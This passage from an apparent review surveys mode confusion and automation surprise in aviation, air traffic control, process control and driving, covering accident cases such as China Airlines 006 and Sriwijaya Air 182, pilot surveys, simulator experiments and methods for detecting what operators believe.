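In the invented example of the damaged aircraft, the cycle never starts if the controller restores the aircraft's response before the pilot reacts. *Human Pilot Interaction with Fast Adapting Flight Control System* (2022) reports a similar result. In its analysis, the pilot's behavior becomes somewhat irregular at the moment of failure, but a fast controller keeps the physical workload low and the pilot goes on flying as before. In experiments where pilots flew through control surface failures, their errors and stick inputs grew with the time the controller took to adapt.

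The 2022 result comes from analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a flight test. It also depends on the controller adapting in the right direction. NASA's controller changed its gain so quickly during Pilot A's bad run that the vehicle became harder to predict.

Successful adaptation may also hide a failure from the pilot. If the aircraft feels no different, the pilot may not realize that it has less control power in reserve until a maneuver demands more than is left. Fast adaptation would then prevent a mismatch in timing but leave the transition hidden, so the pilot would still need a warning about the failure, however well the aircraft flies.

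### Assistants that change who does the work

Other adaptive systems change the division of work between operator and machine. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a prototype assistant for controllers who manage aircraft en route between airports. CODA can take over routine tasks such as changing a transponder code, but keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job in every mode.

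In *Manual* mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In *Proactive-Light*, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In *Proactive-Strong*, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto.

The mode depends on three indices: traffic, task load and the controller's mental state, which CODA estimates from physiological and behavioral signals. Each index has a current and a predicted value, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and CODA combines them into a score:

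score = w_c × current value + w_p × predicted value,

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic expected soon give (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

To avoid constant switching, CODA becomes more active only after the score has stayed above one threshold for a minimum time, and less active only after the score has fallen below a lower threshold. Suppose the thresholds between Manual and Proactive-Light are 2.25 and 1.75. At a score of 2, CODA is in Manual if traffic has been building up, but in Proactive-Light if traffic has been easing off. A controller therefore cannot infer the mode from the traffic alone, just as the 737 pilots could not infer from their displays what the autopilot would do with a new altitude. CODA's designers avoid the 737's fault by always showing the mode.

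CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only if its estimate of the controller's mental state is sufficiently reliable, and it must leave that mode if the estimate becomes unreliable. This is a sensible precaution against acting on a wrong estimate, but a sensor problem could change the mode while traffic is as heavy as before. A controller who had come to expect CODA to start routine tasks would then have to approve each one.

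A task's eligibility for CODA can also change. CODA may suggest a speed adjustment to smooth the flow of traffic, but the same adjustment is the controller's task if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. CODA may not have the information to distinguish the two cases, for example when a controller is deliberately delaying an instruction to keep options open, so Veyrié and colleagues want controllers to be able to reject or reclaim a task at any time before CODA starts it.

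They developed these rules and the display in three workshops. Participants included eight controllers who worked as instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience, and three student controllers. One complaint about the prototype was that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". Participants also rejected a five-second veto period as much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They wanted the display to cover five or six minutes into the past and the future, because they plan that far ahead.

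These times came up in the last workshop, which included only two controllers, so they are starting points for a test. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the display helps controllers keep track of the mode. They also used a questionnaire to collect 215 judgments from project partners, students and controllers about when the assistant should become more or less active, but a busy controller might react differently.

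An assistant's advice can also change too often for a person to use. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe human and machine as two decision loops that may run at very different speeds. In their hypothetical example, an AI system recommends a landing order to a controller, and small changes in its input keep altering the recommendation. By the time the controller has understood one order, another may have replaced it. The controller may then ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. Separate thresholds like CODA's can steady a simple output, but Larwood and colleagues caution that this may not always be possible. Their method helps designers look for such failures early, but they present no data on how often the failures occur.

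### Displays that rearrange themselves

A machine can also change what it shows. In the master's thesis *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) asks how generative AI could adapt control room displays, using oil and gas production as the main example. During a disturbance, such a display might bring forward the readings that matter and hide the rest.

This could help an operator who faces hundreds of values and alarms, but operators also rely on remembering where things are on the screen, and it could disrupt that. One operator told Öberg that he or she had learned where everything was, and that changing the layout would slow the search for errors. An operator leader compared a display that changes with the situation to having someone move the folders on a computer desktop. When a reading is missing from its usual place, the operator also has to work out whether the process has changed or only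 the display.

The same operator was more positive about a dedicated alarm screen that stays in one place while its contents adapt, for instance by showing what had solved a similar problem before. Öberg's six design principles likewise favor limited, predictable adaptation under the operator's control.

The evidence for these principles consists of opinions. The thesis's abstract mentions interviews with eight operators, but its list of participants contains one operator and one operator leader, both from the pulp and paper industry. The other six were designers, managers and technical specialists. Six designers then tried out three of the principles by sketching a display for a process that separates oil from water. Nobody built an adaptive display or measured whether operators understood a process better with one.

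### Theories of human-AI conflict

A more abstract approach treats the operator and the machine as two decision-makers and measures how much they differ. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, distinguishes between differences in observation, interpretation and action. Wen uses "AI" very broadly, to include any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator.

For a single quantity, such as the oil level in a tank, the difference in observation is

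x_A − x_H = (f_S + f_C) − (f_H + f_I).

The machine's reading, x_A, may contain errors from a sensor fault (f_S) or a cyberattack (f_C). The human's reading, x_H, may contain errors from a mistake (f_H) or sabotage (f_I). Wen calls the conflict *diverging* if the distance between the two readings grows from one moment to the next, and *converging* if it shrinks.

If the human reads the level correctly, the type of fault determines how the disagreement develops. A sensor that always reads 10 centimeters too high produces a constant disagreement, and one that drifts steadily from the truth produces a growing one. A temporary delay in the data produces a disagreement that disappears when the delay ends. Wen expects that a controller can offset a fault only up to a certain strength, and suggests that a third person could settle any remaining conflict.

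The equation also shows that agreement does not guarantee safety. If the sensor reads 10 centimeters too high and the operator makes the same error, the difference is zero but both are wrong. The operator and machine can also agree on an action while interpreting the situation differently. For the first 70 seconds on flight 1951, the crew's plan and the autothrottle's landing mode both called for idle thrust.

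Wen then calculates risk as the probability of a conflict times its severity. The probability rises from 0 to 1 with the distance d, following an assumed statistical distribution, and the severity is e^d − 1. Doubling d from 0.5 to 1 raises the severity from 0.65 to 1.72. These numbers mean little until someone decides how to scale the distance, because half a meter and 50 centimeters would otherwise give very different results. Wen also concedes that human observation and interpretation are hard to quantify.

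Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), applies the method to simulated process equipment, including an oil and gas separator and a chemical reactor. Simulations can show how a disagreement would develop under the model's assumptions, but they can't confirm that operators behave that way. The basic equation also takes the errors as given, so it does not capture the kind of loop NASA found, in which each side's reasonable response made the other's worse.

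### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, present the same problem in a new setting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent well requires a mental model of a large and varied stream of information. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how often supervisors are wrong.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) provides some direct evidence from a user study. Participants misunderstood when and why they needed to take over from the agent. Some thought they should give it one step at a time, so they began by describing only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and the users felt trapped. In terms of mode confusion, they misjudged the agent's goal and therefore what it would do next.

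None of the participants had used an AI agent before, so some of this confusion may disappear with practice. For the same reason, the study cannot show what happens when an agent changes after people have learned to work with it. To find out, an experimenter would have to let people get used to an agent, change its behavior, and measure how accurately they predict its next action before and after the change.

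## How operators notice the mismatch

A false belief about the task state can last until the operator gets evidence against it. The evidence may be a display, such as the grey symbol on the invented driver's dashboard, or an alert, such as the stick shaker on flight 1951. A colleague or someone outside the machine may point out the error. In the 1989 incident with the 737's altitude dial, a controller asked the pilots for their altitude, and they learned that they were still climbing. The machine may also do something visibly wrong, as the MD-88 did when it climbed through 5,000 feet.

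Operators can notice a mismatch from displays, alerts, other people, or the machine's behavior, but none of these is dependable. A display can show a change immediately, but pilots often miss or misread mode annunciations. An alert reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it often sounds only when the machine is close to a limit. A colleague in the same cockpit has seen the same displays and may hold the same false belief. An outside controller probably doesn't share that belief, but knows little about what the automation is doing. The machine's behavior is hard to ignore once it becomes extreme, but another part of the automation may hide it until then.

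### Two accounts of surprise

Researchers disagree about why operators can overlook such evidence for minutes and then suddenly see it. De Boer and Dekker compare two explanations in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017).

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, stress trust and attention. They reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Operators who have long seen the automation work come to trust it too much and check it less. While nothing contradicts that trust, the habit strengthens, and they miss or discount information and lose track of the situation. A single visible failure can then reduce their trust considerably. The model is *normative*, meaning that it compares how operators divide their attention with an ideal,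 and it is intended to help make them less prone to complacency.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) start from *sensemaking*, the continuous activity of fitting events to an explanation. An operator's current explanation, or *frame*, guides what they look for and how they interpret it. The operator may overlook evidence that doesn't fit until they suddenly realize that it contradicts what they expected. A small correction to the frame is sometimes enough. After a more fundamental surprise, the operator has to question the frame, gather more information and perhaps replace the frame with another, which is called *reframing*. On this view, pilots need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

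In the first account, the driver missed the grey symbol because her cruise control had always worked and she had stopped checking it. In the second, a wrong frame led her to take the steady speed as a sign that the cruise control was working. Both could be true, since the first would explain why she missed the symbol and the second why she misread the speed.

### What 200 pilots reported

De Boer and Dekker tested the accounts with questionnaires from 200 airline pilots recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, websites and preflight briefings. The median pilot had 7,500 flying hours. The pilots answered questions about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported such an event.

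Pilots had an average of about three of these surprises a year, by the survey's estimate. About 90 percent led to no undesired aircraft state, and only one damaged the aircraft. A pilot would therefore have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each account and compared them with the answers.

| Question | Prediction from over-trust | Prediction from sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
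|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, often considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who or what revealed the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | Often the pilot, without outside help | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% through an alert, 5% through a colleague, and none through a controller |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction, among other causes |

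They concluded that the answers fit sensemaking on all three points. The support is weaker than that suggests.

The survey's wording made pilots likely to say they had noticed the surprise themselves, because someone who exclaims "What is it doing now?" has already noticed something. If a colleague catches a wrong mode early, there may be nothing to exclaim about. A survey also can't count mismatches that nobody noticed. A pilot who noticed three surprises a year and missed ten harmless ones would give the same answers as one who noticed three and missed none. Incident reports can include mismatches that someone else noticed first, such as the 1989 climb.

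Operators who notice a problem themselves may also have been prompted by an outside cue. A pilot who sees the aircraft turn the wrong way would tick "myself", although the turn prompted the discovery. This is compatible with the over-trust account, because even a complacent pilot may notice a large enough deviation.

The pilots' answers about trust may have another explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey's prediction applies best to people whose trust has grown for a long time without contradiction. Pilots who are surprised three times a year have had their trust contradicted before, so one more surprise may not change their opinion. Pilots who blame their own wrong input also have little reason to trust the machine less. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reported trust is a limited measure. They also acknowledge that pilots might prefer to remember events they resolved themselves, though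 they consider this explanation slightly far-fetched.

The causes are the hardest part to interpret. The most common answer, "system malfunction", supports neither account if taken literally. De Boer and Dekker treat it as evidence for sensemaking. They read it as a sign that the pilot had not understood the system, because airliner equipment has to meet strict requirements and seldom fails. That may well be right for many of the events, and they suggest studying individual events to establish whether a faulty mental model lay behind them.

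The percentages for the other causes also have different bases. Pilots could choose several reasons for each event, and the survey reports too much trust as 12 percent, or 38 of the 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21 percent. The figures for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems (19 percent) and wrong manual input (24 percent) look like shares of events, because otherwise the five causes reported would leave only about three of the 315 reasons for all the other options on the form. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. On another question, about surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge slightly higher, at 3.1 on a six-point scale compared with 2.9 for too much trust.

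The survey is therefore good evidence that pilots often notice surprises before harm occurs, but it does little to help us decide between the two theories.

### How an autopilot can hide a fault

Both accounts assume that there is evidence for the operator to notice. *Masking* occurs when automation hides the signs of a fault by compensating for it. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) explains masking as a result of the autopilot's normal operation. An autopilot measures the difference between the desired and actual flight path and moves the controls to reduce it. If it succeeds, the flight path looks normal, and the evidence of the fault is in the position of the controls.

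A simple calculation shows why the fault can then appear so abruptly. Suppose a fault rolls the aircraft to the right, and it takes *d* degrees of left control wheel to keep the wings level. If the autopilot can turn the wheel by at most *L* degrees, the part of the fault it leaves uncorrected, in degrees of wheel, is

uncorrected roll = max(0, *d* − *L*).

If the autopilot can turn the wheel up to 23 degrees, it fully corrects a fault that needs 20 degrees, and the wings stay level. A fault that needs 26 degrees leaves 3 uncorrected, so the aircraft begins to roll slowly. If the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and lets the wheel return to the center, the uncorrected part jumps from 3 degrees to 26.

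US aviation guidance for small aircraft warns that an autopilot may mask changes that a pilot would otherwise feel through the controls. It advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when they can see ice on the aircraft. Van den Eijkel objects that neither the certification standards nor the operating manuals give pilots examples of what might happen if they leave it on.

### China Airlines flight 006

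On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine failed to speed up with the others, then lost all power. The uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it could oppose this only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. In *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

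| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centered | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still near the limit | Level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | Still near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The crew knew that the engine had failed, but not how much correction the autopilot was applying or that it was nearing the limit of what it could apply. For about two and a half minutes the wheel moved further left, while the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, stayed almost level. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check its position.

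The attitude indicator showed a growing right bank for 52 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, so masking by the autopilot does not explain why he missed the bank during that time. His attention was fixed on the airspeed indicator next to it because the aircraft was slowing down. The first officer finished a radio call, looked up and told him that the aircraft was banking right, but at about that moment the captain was already disconnecting the autopilot to get the nose down faster. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it named the captain's preoccupation with the engine failure and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

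Within four seconds of the disconnection, the wheel returned to the center and the autopilot's correction was gone. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The captain compared his attitude indicator with the first officer's and the standby instrument, and all three looked the same, but the pilots still concluded that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer decided that the other three engines had lost power too. The NTSB rejected both explanations and found that the pilots had become disoriented. The crew now knew that something was badly wrong but misunderstood what it was. The captain began to regain control when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

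Boeing's training manual described a way to prevent the sudden change. With the autopilot still on, the pilot should add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centered, and only then disconnect. The rudder would then correct the imbalance that the autopilot had been correcting with the wheel, and the pilot would take over an aircraft that was nearly in balance.

### Sriwijaya Air flight 182

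Masking also contributed to the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, shortly after it left Jakarta on 9 January 2021. Two automatic systems were compensating. According to FlightGlobal, friction kept the right thrust lever from moving back when the autothrottle called for less power, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to make up the difference. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the left while the autopilot was commanding a right turn. The right bank decreased until the wings were level, and the aircraft kept rolling left. At 37 degrees, a "bank angle" warning sounded. According to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*, a monitor that should have disengaged the autothrottle activated late.

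The "bank angle" warning does not indicate a direction, and the autopilot was holding the control wheel to the right. Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* lists as a contributing factor that this may have led the crew to assume the aircraft was rolling too far right. The recorded movements fit that explanation. According to *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, the autopilot disconnected, someone steered left for four seconds, and the left bank increased to about 49 degrees before the wheel moved right. All 62 people on board died. The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* reports that the investigators had no recording of the captain's voice. What the crew believed therefore remains an inference.

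The masking was only partial. The Jakarta Post's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) quotes investigators as saying the pilots could have checked the engine readings, the thrust levers and the roll angle. The left engine had fallen as low as 34 percent while the right remained at about 92. The investigators suggested complacency as a reason for the poor monitoring, which fits the over-trust account. If the crew did take the wheel's position as evidence of a right bank, sensemaking better explains why they steered left. In that case, the warning may have ended their belief that all was well, but they then wrongly believed the plane was banking right.

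### The Delft experiment

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people notice a fault sooner when they control a system by hand than when they monitor an autopilot, which can hide the fault. In simple tracking tasks, people who controlled a system themselves noticed changes in its behavior faster than people who only watched. But in a simulated large jet, pilots monitoring an autopilot noticed deviations from the flight path faster than pilots who were flying, perhaps because flying took so much of their attention.

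Van den Eijkel tested the idea at Delft University of Technology with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. The pilots believed they were judging how realistic the simulation was. Each pilot had a gradual fault on two flights, one flown by hand and one on autopilot, mixed with four other flights. The pilots talked throughout as if to a copilot, and detection time was measured from the start of the fault to their first remark that something was wrong.

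In one fault, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The autopilot corrected the roll, but the engine instruments showed the loss of power. In the other, ice made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise, but no display showed the problem. The autopilot held the nose down by pushing the control column forward. After 92 seconds the column could go no further, and the aircraft began to stall.

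| Fault | Flying | Mean detection time | Range | Main cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | On autopilot | 20.4 s | 9–39 s | Engine pressure reading (13 of 20) |
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 s | 8–42 s | Movement of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | On autopilot | 77.7 s | 52–95 s | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 s | 37–92 s | Repeated need to push or trim the nose down (20 of 20) |

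For the engine failure, the difference was negligible (p = 0.888). Pilots on autopilot lost some of the feel of the aircraft but had more time to look at the engine instruments. They also controlled the throttle themselves, and five of them noticed the falling airspeed first. For icing, pilots flying by hand were about 8 seconds faster on average (p = 0.058). If flying by hand made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100.

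*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, uses the same data but interprets them inconsistently. The researchers conclude that the results support the idea that manual flight helps pilots detect subtle problems, but they warn in the abstract that it does not necessarily help when the displays show nothing. The abstract is closer to the evidence. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.06 as marginally significant, and the icing result only just meets that limit. The later version also prints the median detection times in a column labelled as standard deviations. The thesis gives the actual standard deviations, which for icing are about 15 seconds, nearly twice the average difference between the two ways of flying.

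The clearest result was that pilots who rested their hands on the control column during the icing flight on autopilot noticed the problem sooner. The median detection time was 69 seconds for the 13 who did so and 92 seconds for the other seven (p = 0.008). Two of the 13 noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with six of the seven. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more attentive in general. Holding it also did not help with every fault. In the engine failure, no pilot named the movement of the controls as the first cue, although more than half had their hands on them.

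This cue exists only if the autopilot moves the pilot's controls along with the control surfaces. The simulated Seneca had such *back-driven* controls, as most current aircraft do. Some newer fly-by-wire designs do not, so a pilot holding the controls would not feel the autopilot move them.

Pilots flying by hand could also hide the fault from themselves. Two of the 20 noticed the icing only at the stall, apparently because they had been correcting the rising nose without realizing it. Others became suspicious and stopped trimming and applying force so they could see what the aircraft would do, which worked because they were no longer correcting for the fault.

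Faults may be easier or harder to notice on an airliner than in the experiment. The pilots did not know the aircraft well, which probably slowed them down, and on a jet airliner faults like these would set off alerts. But people in a simulator expect trouble, which makes faults easier to notice.

Pilots who noticed a fault did not always find its cause. All of them identified the engine failure before the flight ended, but only six named icing as a plausible cause of the other problem. Many suspected runaway trim, a jammed elevator or a shift in the cargo. These pilots had detected the mismatch, but their understanding still did not match the aircraft's actual state.

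## How a machine can detect and display the mismatch

In the icing flights at Delft, the autopilot's commands showed how far it was pushing the column forward to hold the nose down, but nothing in the autopilot measured whether the pilot had noticed. Any machine that tries to detect a mismatch can read its own state from memory, but it has to infer the operator's belief from the operator's actions, gaze or bodily reactions.

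This evidence is often ambiguous. In the invented cruise-control case, the car's computer records that the brake tap put the cruise control on standby, and a sensor shows that the driver's foot is off the accelerator. She might keep her foot off it because she thinks the cruise control is active, or because she knows it is on standby and is content to coast.

A detector of inattention can miss a wrong belief, because an operator may look straight at the display and misunderstand it. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names two main causes of surprise, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation, and argues that each needs its own means of detection and its own remedy. An alert that draws the pilot's eyes back to the display can supply missing information, but it does little for a pilot who doesn't know what a label on it means.

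| Method | Input | Inference | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity tracking | Control inputs, machine state, instructions to the operator | Whether the action fits the situation | A flagged action or omission | Flags a deliberate choice, or misses a false belief that has not yet affected any action |
| Estimate of perception | Time since the change, whether the operator expected it, gaze if available | How likely the operator is to know of the change | A probability | Treats a look as understanding |
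| Gaze measures | Where the eyes rest and how often they move | Whether attention is on the task | An attention score or a warning | Mistakes the effects of traffic or automation for distraction |
| Physiological measures | Brain activity, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance | Workload or awareness | A score | Cannot tell what the operator is aware or unaware of |

### Comparing actions with the situation

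Todd Callantine describes his Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS) in the proceedings of the *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (Johnson, 2002). CATS monitors pilots only through their actions. It contains a model of the crew's job that breaks "fly the aircraft" down into activities as small as a single button press, and specifies the conditions under which a pilot should preferably do each one. CATS uses the state of the aircraft and the latest air traffic control clearance to work out which activities are due, then compares them with what the pilots do. It can flag an action that doesn't fit, an action with the wrong value, or an action that is due but missing.

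Callantine ran CATS on data from flight tests of a NASA Boeing 757. In his example, the aircraft was level at 12,000 feet when the crew received clearance to climb to 16,000. CATS predicted that a pilot would dial the new altitude into the mode control panel, but a pilot pressed the vertical navigation button instead. Because some unpredicted actions are acceptable alternatives, CATS checked how the aircraft responded before classifying the press. Vertical navigation cannot engage until the pilot has set a new altitude, so the aircraft stayed in altitude hold, and CATS classed the press as an error.

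A pilot began to dial the altitude but made a second error by pressing the vertical navigation button again before finishing. Once the altitude was set, a pilot twice pressed the button for a different climb mode, flight level change. CATS had predicted vertical navigation, but it accepted both presses because flight level change engaged and was a legitimate way to climb. The crew engaged vertical navigation about 42 seconds after the start of the example.

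The first press has at least two explanations. The pilot may have believed that the altitude was already set, or may have known that it wasn't and pressed the buttons in the wrong order. CATS cannot distinguish a false belief from a slip. This may not matter for an immediate warning, because "set the altitude first" is the right advice in both cases. It matters more for predicting the pilot's next mistake, because a pilot with a false belief is likely to act on it again.

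The errors in the example were real but harmless, and Callantine points out that it would be unreasonable to hold test pilots to strict procedures. Some departures from his model may have been deliberate. One example is not enough to establish how often CATS would raise a false alarm or miss an error on airline flights. CATS processed the data at 12 to 22 times real time, which is fast enough for live use.

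CATS depends on complete and accurate data. In this version, observers in the cockpit supplied the clearances, and the data did not include what the pilots typed into the flight management computer. It would therefore have had no record of the entry made by the crew who left an old cruising altitude in the computer and were surprised when their aircraft did not descend. The method also assumes that the aircraft's systems are working properly. On flight 1951, a tracker using the height from the faulty altimeter would have compared the crew's actions with the wrong situation.

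Even with perfect data, activity tracking detects a false belief only when it leads the operator to take a wrong action or omit a necessary one. The driver with the grey symbol does nothing wrong on the downhill stretch, because she doesn't need to act there. A tracker could detect her mistake only when the road levels out and she doesn't press the accelerator, shortly before she could notice it herself.

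### Estimating what the operator has seen

A machine could act earlier if it could estimate whether the operator knows about a change. A simple version multiplies two probabilities:

P(knows) = P(looked) × P(understood, given a look).

Suppose the automation changes mode when the pilot had no reason to expect it. In eye-tracking data from Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, pilots had not looked at 40 percent of such changes after 20 seconds, so the probability that this pilot has looked by then is about 0.6. If we assume, for illustration, that half of the pilots who look also understand the change, the probability that this pilot knows about it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

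An eye tracker replaces the first probability with an observation. If the pilot has not looked, the estimate falls nearly to zero, leaving only the chance that a colleague mentioned the change or the pilot saw it in peripheral vision. If the pilot has looked, the estimate rises only to 0.5. Gaze is therefore better evidence that an operator has missed a change than that the operator has understood it.

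In the flights with the unexpected VNAV ALT mode, nine pilots looked at the mode label but did nothing, and seven never looked at it. A detector that counted a look as proof of awareness would have flagged only those seven.

Many gaze measures describe how the eyes move in general, such as the share of time a driver looks at the center of the road or how widely the gaze spreads, rather than whether the driver looks at a particular display. Researchers use them to detect *cognitive distraction*, in which drivers are thinking about something other than driving, such as a phone call. But traffic and automation may change the same measures. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) examines this problem with data from a driving simulator in which people drove through six scenarios and could switch adaptive cruise control on or off. Even a detector that corrected for these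 influences would detect only distraction, and a driver who is paying full attention to the road can still be wrong about what the cruise control is doing.

*Using Eye-Tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2022) presents a machine-learning model that predicts a driver's situation awareness while they are taking over from an automated car, when a gap in awareness is most dangerous. Situation awareness means perceiving the important elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The model uses self-reported data as well as eye movements, so a car on the road would need a way to get that data from the driver.

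### Signals from the body

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested how much more a machine could learn from a full set of sensors. Thirty-one people, seven of whom had flown an aircraft before, wore sensors that recorded their eye movements, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and, by two methods, brain activity. They performed a simplified piloting job in which they watched dials and lights, answered radio calls, kept fuel tanks at the right level and took over when an autopilot failed.

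The researchers froze the 24-minute simulation twelve times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A perception question might ask whether a fuel pump was on. A comprehension question might ask whether a tank was filling or emptying, which requires knowing how several pumps interact. A projection question might ask whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds.

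Smith and colleagues then built models to predict the scores from the sensor data and tested them on observations they had not used to fit the models. They report the results as Q², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average score. The last column of the table converts each Q² into the reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error, 1 − √(1 − Q²).

| What the model predicted | Q² | Typical error compared with guessing the average |
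|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 7% smaller |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | No smaller |
| Projection | 0.26 | 14% smaller |
| Total score | 0.36 | 20% smaller |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels, because their models did better than models trained on shuffled scores. This is a weak standard for comprehension, since a machine cannot use a model that only matches the average to determine whether a particular operator has understood the situation. Comprehension is also the level that matters most for pilots who read a mode label and misunderstand it.

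The body may still give signs of comprehension despite the poor result. Six yes-or-no questions make a noisy test, because someone who guesses every answer has an 11 percent chance of getting at least five right, and no model can predict lucky guesses. The total score is less noisy because it rests on 18 questions, which may partly explain why the model predicted it best.

These models are also not yet ready to give live warnings. Each prediction is a general score for a trial of about two minutes. A low score would not show whether the operator was wrong about a pump, the autopilot or the radio, so the machine could not determine what to correct. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) instead combines physiological and behavioral data to classify mental workload. High workload makes an operator more likely to miss a mode change, but it does not show that the operator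 has missed one, and relaxed operators can miss them too.

### What a driver's behavior reveals about the mode

Driving researchers have studied the operator's belief about the mode more directly, because one car may now offer several kinds of automation. In an *assisted* mode, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In an *automated* mode, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may attend to something else. A driver who mistakes assisted mode for automated mode may stop watching the road while still responsible for watching it.

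Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, consider a driver in assisted mode who picks up a phone and answers a text message. A detector might wrongly conclude that the driver believes the car is in automated mode, when the driver knows which mode is active and has decided to text anyway. A detector might also miss a false belief, because the driver may behave correctly by chance or because the car's interface prompts the right action.

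| | Driver behaves correctly for the mode | Driver behaves wrongly for the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is right about the mode | Mode awareness | Deliberate misuse, or some other cause |
| Driver is wrong about the mode | Coincidence, or a prompt from the interface | Mode confusion |

A detector that measures only behavior can identify what an operator is doing, but not whether the operator has mistaken the machine's mode. This matters for the response, because a message that assisted mode is active doesn't help a driver who already knows that and is texting anyway.

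Plum and Shi know of no standard way to measure drivers' awareness of driving modes. Researchers infer it from drivers' reactions to automation errors, their eye movements, what else they do while driving, or questionnaires. They also define the term differently. Some use it to mean knowledge of the active mode, while others include knowledge of all the modes the car offers and what each one does. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, so that one can rule out an explanation that another leaves open. Without an agreed measure of what the driver actually believes, a detector's accuracy figure is hard to interpret, because it may only show that the detector agrees with another imperfect test.

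Eye movements might help a machine infer who the driver thinks is responsible for driving. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers in a simulator shifted their gaze to the speedometer less often when the car was driving itself, and to the central mirror least often in manual driving. Around a handover or takeover, they looked more often at the environment and at a tablet. If a driver in assisted mode moved her eyes as people do in automated mode, that would be some evidence that she thought the car was responsible. However, the study compares average patterns across modes and does not classify what an individual driver believes. A bored or overconfident driver might also move her eyes the same way.

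A machine could also use information about its own design to predict when confusion is likely. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, applied model checking to the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which holds either a set speed or a distance from the car ahead. They assumed that the driver could see the car's speed but not its other internal variables, then searched for transitions that would be hard to predict. For example, when the car stops behind another, it enters a hold mode and starts a timer. The system resumes following if the car ahead moves off before the timer runs out, and otherwise goes to standby without any action by the driver.

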